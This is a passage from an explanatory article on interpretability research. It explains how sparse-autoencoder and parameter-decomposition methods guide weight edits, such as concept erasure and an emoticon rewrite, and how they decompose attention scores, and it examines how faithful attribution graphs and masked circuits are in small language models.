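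By 2025, researchers were also trying to remove whole concepts. Methods such as MEMIT, a successor to ROME, treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that erasing a concept such as uranium this way would mean listing every relation the model has learned about it. Their method, PISCES, uses SAE features instead. Because an MLP's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' write directions, an SAE trained on the output can also split up the write directions. PISCES finds features whose directions promote words related to the concept, selects the neurons that contain them most strongly, and rewrites those neurons' output weights with the features set to negative values. It leaves the other neurons unchanged because the SAE's reconstruction errors add up with each neuron rewritten.

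This is how they compared on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, as percentages of the unedited model's scores:

| Method | Target concept (lower is better) | Similar topics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |

AlphaEdit is another fact editor, while ELM and RMU train the model to unlearn a concept. PISCES removed the concept about as well as ELM and MEMIT, given margins of error of more than four points, but damaged related knowledge much less. The fact editors were tested on a task they were not designed for, so their poor results are weak evidence of how well they change single facts.

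PISCES shows that an activation-based decomposition can guide a permanent, fairly precise edit. However, it uses only the SAE's matrices and drops the threshold that determines when each latent is active. That threshold applies to the combined output of all the neurons, but PISCES edits each neuron separately, so the edit is not equivalent to switching the latent off.

Later work edits other parts of the network. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) changes both the input and output weights of an MLP, because editing only the input weights suppresses access to a concept but leaves its content in the output weights. When a filter limits the edit to the neurons most central to the concept, it affects fewer than 3% of MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B and fewer than 5% in Llama 3.1 8B. *PEAK* (2026) describes the step from SAE features to permanent erasure in image generators as "largely unexplored".

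### Rewriting an emoticon subcomponent

Bushnaq and colleagues tested editing with parameter decomposition on their four-layer language model. They wanted the model to turn every emoticon into a surprised face by predicting "o" after the eyes, which might be a colon, a semicolon, an equals sign or an X. These characters have many other uses, so the edit could not make the model predict "o" after every occurrence.

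Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the MLP output matrix of layer 2 that were active on the first character of an emoticon and had little or no activation elsewhere, even on the same characters in other contexts. They chose one, number 2359, with read direction V and write direction U. They kept V and replaced U with a direction that promotes "o":

W′ = W − (U + α u_o/‖u_o‖)Vᵀ

Here u_o is the vector that the model's final matrix uses to score the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula removes UVᵀ, the original subcomponent, and adds −α(u_o/‖u_o‖)Vᵀ. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons. If the reading is −4 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent adds 12 units in the direction of "o". (The paper's figure captions describe the edit as adding to U, but the formula replaces it.)

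They measured side effects by the KL divergence between the edited and original models' predictions. One measure covered the 20 tokens before and after each token where the subcomponent was important. The other covered tokens where it was not important, from across the whole dataset.

For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small trained update to a weight matrix, on the same matrix. Each training example consisted of an emoticon token and the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded the prediction of "o" and penalised changes to the predictions on the surrounding tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty, as they varied α for the manual edit, and compared side effects with the probability of "o":

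| LoRA training data | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | Better than the manual edit | Worse than the manual edit |
| 947 examples | Better than the manual edit | Better than the manual edit |

The manual edit worked as intended and needed no training of its own, but its only advantage in this comparison was over a LoRA trained on about 400 tokens. Even that advantage depends on whether one counts the roughly 13 billion tokens already used for the decomposition. The LoRA also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers used subcomponent 2359 to select its training examples.

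Goodfire concludes in its summary that such precise edits demonstrate that VPD identifies real computational machinery. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that V is a good emoticon detector. The edit discards the subcomponent's original write direction, so its success does not test whether U describes what the network did with the information V reads. A researcher might also get a suitable read direction by training a linear classifier on the neuron activations, and could insert it into W with a similar formula. The experiment didn't include an edit based on a classifier, an SAE or a transcoder, so it doesn't show that the mismatch would have prevented such an edit.

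The success measure is also generous, because it covers only the tokens on which subcomponent 2359 is active. It leaves out how often the edited model completes other emoticons with "o", even though five more subcomponents respond to emoticons. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example, choosing the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents exclusively for it.

They nevertheless see promise where training examples are hard to label or where the edit itself should be interpretable. They suggest choosing a write direction that disturbs layer 3 less, or training a LoRA whose read or write directions must match those of particular subcomponents. The second idea would keep some of the interpretability while training determines the rest of the edit.

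The researchers also tested whether an explanation can predict the effect of removing parts of the model. On the text "<u,v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two MLP subcomponents that the explanation identified as important lowered this to 0.158 and 0.243 individually, and to 0.046 together. The explanation was less reliable for attention. Removing its layer 1 attention output subcomponents from the real model, at the position of "v", reduced the probability to 0.015. When the researchers ran only the subcomponents in the explanation and removed the same ones, the probability stayed at about 1, which would have made the removal seem harmless. With adversarial masks on the remaining parts of the model, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the real result. Adversarial masks tend to lower the probability anyway, so this match may be partly a coincidence.

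### Deleting components from larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tests weight edits on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), also uses rank-one components of a weight matrix, but ties each one to a feature in the activations. A shared encoder determines which features are active, and only their components contribute. These components have to reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD aims to preserve the model's final predictions. ASPD drops VPD's loss for making the components add up to the original weights.

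The researchers compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder fitted to a single weight matrix instead of a whole MLP layer. They took one matrix from each of three models and trained a separate SAE on its output. For each of 50 SAE features, they estimated which components affected it most, subtracted between one and 50 of them from the weights, and divided the change in that feature by the change in all the others. This table shows the result relative to deleting the same number of random components, which would score 1:

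| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In this test, an activation-based method guided weight edits better than VPD did. This is possible because a latent that reads a matrix's input and writes to its output has the same shape as a piece of that matrix. Subtracting the latent from the weights removes its threshold, so the edit also affects inputs on which the latent was inactive. For example, the earlier edit 5I − 5v₁v₁ᵀ removed one feature but disturbed the other two.

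The edits were still far from isolated. Before comparison with random deletions, the scores on Qwen were 0.053 for ASPD, 0.050 for the transcoder and 0.020 for VPD. ASPD's large lead over the transcoder in the table is therefore mostly due to how poorly random deletions of ASPD components scored.

The test also favours ASPD and the transcoder in one respect, since both learn to reproduce the matrix's output, and the effects are measured on that output with the SAE. VPD may have trained badly on these models. On Gemma and Qwen, a language model did hardly better than chance at telling which texts activated the same VPD component. Cao and colleagues ran these tests on their own method, and measured the effects on SAE features instead of on the models' generated text.

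They also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and studied a well-known task in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. One attention head helps by attending to the repeated name so that later heads avoid it. Removing one component from the head's query weights and one from its key weights greatly reduced this attention. This change to the saved weights, chosen based on the explanation, had the expected effect on a specific step of the computation.

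## What remains unexplained at the nonlinearities

Parameter decomposition splits a network into parts that its own architecture can run. But knowing which parts an input needs doesn't explain how the network gets from one to the next, because many of them combine in a softmax or a neuron. Attention scores are the easiest place to start, since a head computes them before it applies softmax.

### An attention score as a sum over pairs

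An attention head multiplies the vector at the current position, x, by a query matrix W_Q. It multiplies the vector at an earlier position, x′, by a key matrix W_K. The score for the earlier position is the dot product of the two results:

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K x′)

VPD writes both matrices as sums of rank-one subcomponents. Let query subcomponent c read along v_c and write along q_c, and let key subcomponent d read along w_d and write along k_d. Then

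W_Q x = Σ_c (v_c · x) q_c

W_K x′ = Σ_d (w_d · x′) k_d

and the dot product of the two sums is a sum over all pairs:

score = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c · x) (q_c · k_d) (w_d · x′)

The outer factors are the two subcomponents' readings on this input, and the middle factor depends only on the weights. The sum is exact if it includes each matrix's remainder as a further part.

Suppose that two query subcomponents read 2 and 1 from the current token, and two key subcomponents read 1 and 3 from an earlier one:

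| | Key subcomponent reading 1 | Key subcomponent reading 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Query subcomponent reading 2 | Middle factor 2, contribution 4 | Middle factor 0, contribution 0 |
| Query subcomponent reading 1 | Middle factor −1, contribution −1 | Middle factor 0.5, contribution 1.5 |

The score is 4.5. Removing the first query subcomponent from W_Q removes the first row, which leaves 0.5.

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed also rotates queries and keys by position before taking their dot product. The middle factor then becomes q_c · R k_d, where the rotation R depends only on the distance between the two positions. Each head has its own middle factors because it uses its own section of q_c and k_d. Layer 1 has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, so there are 720 pairs to consider for each head and distance.

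These fixed numbers come from pieces of the network's own matrices, unlike the fixed links between transcoder latents. They also help explain why a head attends where it does, whereas attribution graphs built from CLTs leave this unexplained.

### One pair, several heads

In layer 1 of this model, one of the six heads places about 60% of its attention on the token just before the current one. Researchers call this a previous-token head, although several other heads in the layer also attend to that token a good deal.

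Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a single pair, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329. The model needs the first on 96.7% of tokens and the second on 99.8%. In several heads, their interaction is strong and positive at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. To determine the interaction's sign, they needed one statistic from data, the sign of each subcomponent's average reading, because a negative reading reverses the pair's effect on the score.

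They then removed query subcomponent 316 from the model. Attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly, while removing other query subcomponents made no distinguishable difference. Subcomponent 316 also interacts with other keys, so this test does not isolate the pair, but subtracting only the pair's contribution from the attention scores on example prompts had the same effect.

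The heads seem to use this shared behaviour to move different information. Their value and output matrices, which determine what they copy, mostly read from directions that overlap no more than those of random matrices. They write to directions that overlap slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues describe both effects as very weak.

Query subcomponent 316 also interacts with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks and which the model needs on 16% of tokens. This interaction tends to be strongest at longer distances. The same part of W_Q therefore contributes to two behaviours, depending on which keys are present.

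Query subcomponent 308 has strong readings on most verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but the model usually needs it only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. The product in the formula also explains this difference. Two key subcomponents respond to those words, and without them the query subcomponent has little to multiply, so it barely changes the scores. As with the neuron that computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), neither side has much effect alone. The mechanism is crude and often directs attention from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

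Sums over pairs describe scores, not the shares of attention that a head uses to mix information. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all positions. Suppose that a pair adds 2 to the score of the previous token, and that the head can attend to only one other token:

| Score of previous token without the pair | Score of other token | Share without the pair | Share with the pair |
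|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.9997 |

The pair contributes the same amount each time, but it raises the share by 0.38, 0.10 or 0.002, because its effect on the share depends on every other pair and on every token the head can attend to.

### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

VPD decomposes six matrices in each layer. Four of them, the query, key and value matrices and the MLP's input matrix, read directly from the residual stream. Apart from normalisation, each reading is a weighted sum of what earlier subcomponents wrote to the stream. The attention output matrix and the MLP's output matrix come after a nonlinearity.

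If input subcomponent c of an MLP has reading a_c and writes u_c to the neurons, then an output subcomponent that reads along v receives

v · σ(Σ_c a_c u_c)

The parts now come from the weights, but the effect of each part depends on all the others, as it does for SAE latents on either side of an MLP. The links between the parts still change with the input.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure links on one prompt at a time. Their attribution from a source subcomponent s to a target t is

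attr(s → t) = (∂a_t/∂a_s)* · a_s · g_s

where a is a subcomponent's reading and g_s is the causal importance of the source. The star means that the derivative includes only direct effects, because the calculation blocks gradients through every other subcomponent. For example, suppose that an intermediate subcomponent m has the reading a_m = 2a_s, and that the target has the reading 3a_s + 4a_m. The ordinary derivative is 11, but the starred derivative is 3. The remaining 8 appears in the graph as a path through m.

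The result is an attribution graph, which records how strongly each part influenced others on one input. A computational graph would also contain the function at each step, so a researcher could calculate the output from it. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have produced only an attribution graph, and that nobody could calculate the model's output from it without the model itself.

A small MLP with three ReLU neurons shows what is missing:

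y = ReLU(x₁) − 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

Its input matrix has two natural subcomponents. A reads x₁ and adds it to all three neurons, while B reads x₂ and subtracts it once from the second neuron and twice from the third. When x₂ is 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1, returns to 0 when x₁ reaches 2, and then stays there. With an importance of 1 for A, the attributions are:

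| x₁ | Output | Attribution from A | Drop in output when A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the attribution suggests that A lowers the output, but the output would be zero without A. The gradient correctly describes a small change in x₁, but it is a mistake to treat it as the effect of the whole part. In the last row, both measures suggest that A does nothing, yet shrinking A to a third of its size would raise the output to 1. VPD's masks would detect this because they include partial removals. The formula for y explains all three rows, but it can't be recovered from the three attributions alone.

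Softmax causes a similar problem when it is saturated, meaning that one position already has nearly all the attention. Suppose that a head attends to two tokens, one carrying the value 1 and the other 0, so that its output equals the first token's share. Let one key subcomponent supply the whole score of the first token, while the other token has a score of 0. If p is the first token's share, the slope of the share with respect to the score is p(1 − p):

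| Score | Share p | Slope | Attribution (score × slope) | Drop in share when the subcomponent is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.4997 |

At a score of 8, the effect of removing this subcomponent is nearly 190 times as large as its attribution. A researcher who kept only the largest attributions would probably discard it, even though the head's choice of token depends on it entirely.

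Attribution graphs can still lead to useful predictions. For the bracket prompt "<u,v", no query in the graph seemed to depend on the comma, so Bushnaq and colleagues wondered whether the model would also predict the bracket straight after "u". It did, with a probability of 0.119, compared with 0.547 after "v".

### Six subcomponents or 150

Even a simple prompt activates hundreds of subcomponents, so Bushnaq and colleagues looked for smaller sets that account for a single prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for new importance values, as low as possible, that still gave "her" a high probability.

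They did this in two ways. The simpler search used the importance values directly as masks, so it tested only what happens when the parts outside the circuit are all absent. The stricter search also varied those parts, both at random and adversarially. The two searches produced graphs of very different sizes:

| Probability of "her" | Graph of 6 subcomponents | Graph of 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
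| Only the graph's parts kept | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Other parts varied at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Other parts varied adversarially | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small graph is easy to understand. Four of its subcomponents carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", through the first MLP and the last attention layer. The other two respond to the verb and promote pronouns such as "her". These six closely match the strongest pathways in the large graph, and they also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

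The subcomponents are not arbitrary either, because removing one of them, an attention output subcomponent in the last layer, changes the real model's top prediction to "his". The researchers also found a six-part graph for "The prince lost his crown", in which the gender-related subcomponents were less specific. When the researchers ran only those six parts on the princess prompt, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default.

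But the adversarial result shows that the model's other parts matter too. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but do not suppress other pathways that would predict different words. The simpler search removes all the other parts at once, including those competing pathways, so it never tests whether something in the full model has to suppress them.

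A graph can give the expected token a higher probability than the full model does because it omits components that favor other tokens. The small graph does this for "her", which Bushnaq and colleagues treat as a further sign that such graphs are unfaithful. But the large graph doesn't reproduce the model's uncertainty either, since it raises the probability from 0.586 to 1.000. Both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the original probability. The researchers describe an alternative that would match the model's full set of predictions at that position, but they did not use it for these graphs.

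The difference between 6 and 150 also has more than one cause. The penalty on importance was 1.0 in the simpler search and 0.09 in the stricter one, which pushed the simpler search much harder to discard parts. The bracket prompt is a better comparison because the penalties were closer, at 0.1 and 0.05. There the simpler search kept 14 subcomponents and the stricter one 158. A twofold difference in penalty seems unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference in size, so the tests with varied parts probably account for most of it.

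### What this means for circuits found by masking

Many methods look for a small circuit by keeping some parts of a network and replacing the rest with zeros or average values. Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem probably affects a large share of this research. In their announcement of the paper, narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they write that it casts "some doubt" on the faithfulness of subnetworks that most other methods find.

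The circuits that Arora and colleagues and Gao and colleagues found are of this general kind, with everything outside the circuit set to average values. Both groups also tested what happens without the circuit, but that test would not reveal everything else that contributes. One of the six princess subcomponents is important by that test, even though the six together are far from a complete explanation.

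This doesn't show that those circuits are wrong. Average activations may preserve some of the background that setting activations to zero removes, and nobody has applied the same adversarial test to them. A circuit may correctly identify the main route to an answer but leave out the parts that suppress other answers. Such a circuit could help researchers choose which parts to study, even if it isn't a reliable basis for deleting everything else.

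The importance of the adversarial result depends on how one intends to use the explanation. The six subcomponents still work when the others vary at random, so most combinations of partial removals would not expose the problem. The adversary could also fit its masks to the random noise on a single prompt. To reduce this risk, Bushnaq and colleagues let it control only subcomponents that were active on the original prompt and varied the others at random. A graph of 14 subcomponents, which they found using random masks but no adversary, also gave "her" a probability below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

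The larger graphs are not complete either. The probability of 0.443 came from only four steps of adversarial search, and a longer search might lower it further. The graph for the prince prompt has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which are also at the same positions in the princess graph. The prince graph's probability for "his" falls from 1.000 to 0.383 under adversarial masks, compared with 0.512 in the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues do not try to explain every part of these graphs. They explain a few strong pathways and give a longer list of parts that also seem to matter.

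### Where subcomponents meet in a neuron

To turn an attribution graph into a computational graph, a researcher would have to describe how subcomponents combine in the MLP's neurons. This could be hopelessly complicated. If 20 subcomponents all interact, there are about a million combinations of present and absent subcomponents. If they interact only within four groups of five, a researcher can study each group's 32 combinations separately.

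Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to expect separate groups. An MLP might store the city where the Eiffel Tower stands and also help with arithmetic on the months of the year. Strong interaction between these two circuits could cause errors in both, so training should discourage it. Related subcomponents, such as those for closing brackets, would still interact, and the few that are active nearly everywhere would presumably affect almost all the others.

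Parts that are always active are also hard to decompose. A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' post announcing the paper suggested that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. The method relies on sparse use to distinguish them.

In a preliminary analysis, Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how strongly pairs of subcomponents in an MLP's input matrix interact. For subcomponents c and d, the measure is a product of two overlaps:

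I(c, d) = [Σ_k |u_ck| |u_dk| / Σ_k u_ck²] × [Σ |g_c a_c| |g_d a_d| / Σ (g_c a_c)²]

The left factor compares two subcomponents' weights to each neuron k, and the right factor compares how strongly they are active and important at the same positions in the text. The measure is 1 when a subcomponent is compared with itself.

Suppose that c writes (2, 1, 0) to three neurons and d writes (0, 1, 2). They share only the second neuron, so the weight overlap is 1/5 in both directions. If c has a reading of 1 at ten positions and d has a reading of 1 at two of those, and both are fully important whenever they are active, then

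I(c, d) = 1/5 × 2/10 = 0.04

I(d, c) = 1/5 × 2/2 = 0.2

The measure is higher for the effect of c on d, because c is always present when d is active. Interactions matter less for c, which is usually active without d.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude from this analysis that subcomponents may tend to interact more simply than in the worst case. They call the result encouraging but far from definitive. They speculate that the training objective helps, because removing many subcomponents in any combination would be hard if they all interacted.

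The measure is crude, as they acknowledge. It records whether two subcomponents affect the same neurons, but not whether the nonlinearity makes their joint effect differ from the sum of their separate effects. If two subcomponents add 5 and 3 to the input of a ReLU neuron, the neuron outputs 8, the sum of its outputs for each alone. If they add 5 and −3, it outputs 2, although the separate outputs would be 5 and 0. The measure treats both cases the same because it ignores signs. It may also miss cases where many small contributions together move a neuron across its threshold.

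The measure also multiplies every reading by its importance, so a part with zero importance cannot count as interacting with anything. This is reasonable if such parts make no difference, but the adversarial tests cast doubt on that, so the measure may miss some interactions that matter.

### Short descriptions of weights and short descriptions of computation

Sparse dictionary methods are designed to find short descriptions of a network's activations, and VPD is designed to find short descriptions of the weights the network needs on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that researchers want a short description of the computation, which neither of these quite is. They acknowledge that the length of the weight description is only a proxy for the length of a description of the computation.

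VPD's penalties on importance and frequency can be the same for two layers even when one layer's function takes more explaining. The input matrix of the three-neuron layer above has two rank-one subcomponents, and with x₂ held at 1, the layer's output rises, falls and then stays flat. If B instead added 10 to every neuron, and all three output weights were 1, the output would be 3x₁ + 30 for every x₁ above −10, which is a straight line. The input matrix would still have two rank-one subcomponents, and if the model needed them equally often in both cases, the penalties would also be the same.

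The argument for the frequency penalty also concerns weights. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the penalty's logarithm by how precisely each subcomponent must be stored. Rounding a subcomponent's numbers causes errors wherever the model uses that subcomponent, so frequently used subcomponents require more precision. If the error grows with the square of the rounding, a subcomponent used 16 times as often requires two more bits per number. This calculation measures how much storage the numbers need, but not how complicated their effects become after passing through the neurons.

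Limiting each subcomponent to rank one and penalising frequent use may still favour simple computations in practice. But Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other ways to hide a complicated computation in a low-rank part. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and they regard finding one as an open problem.
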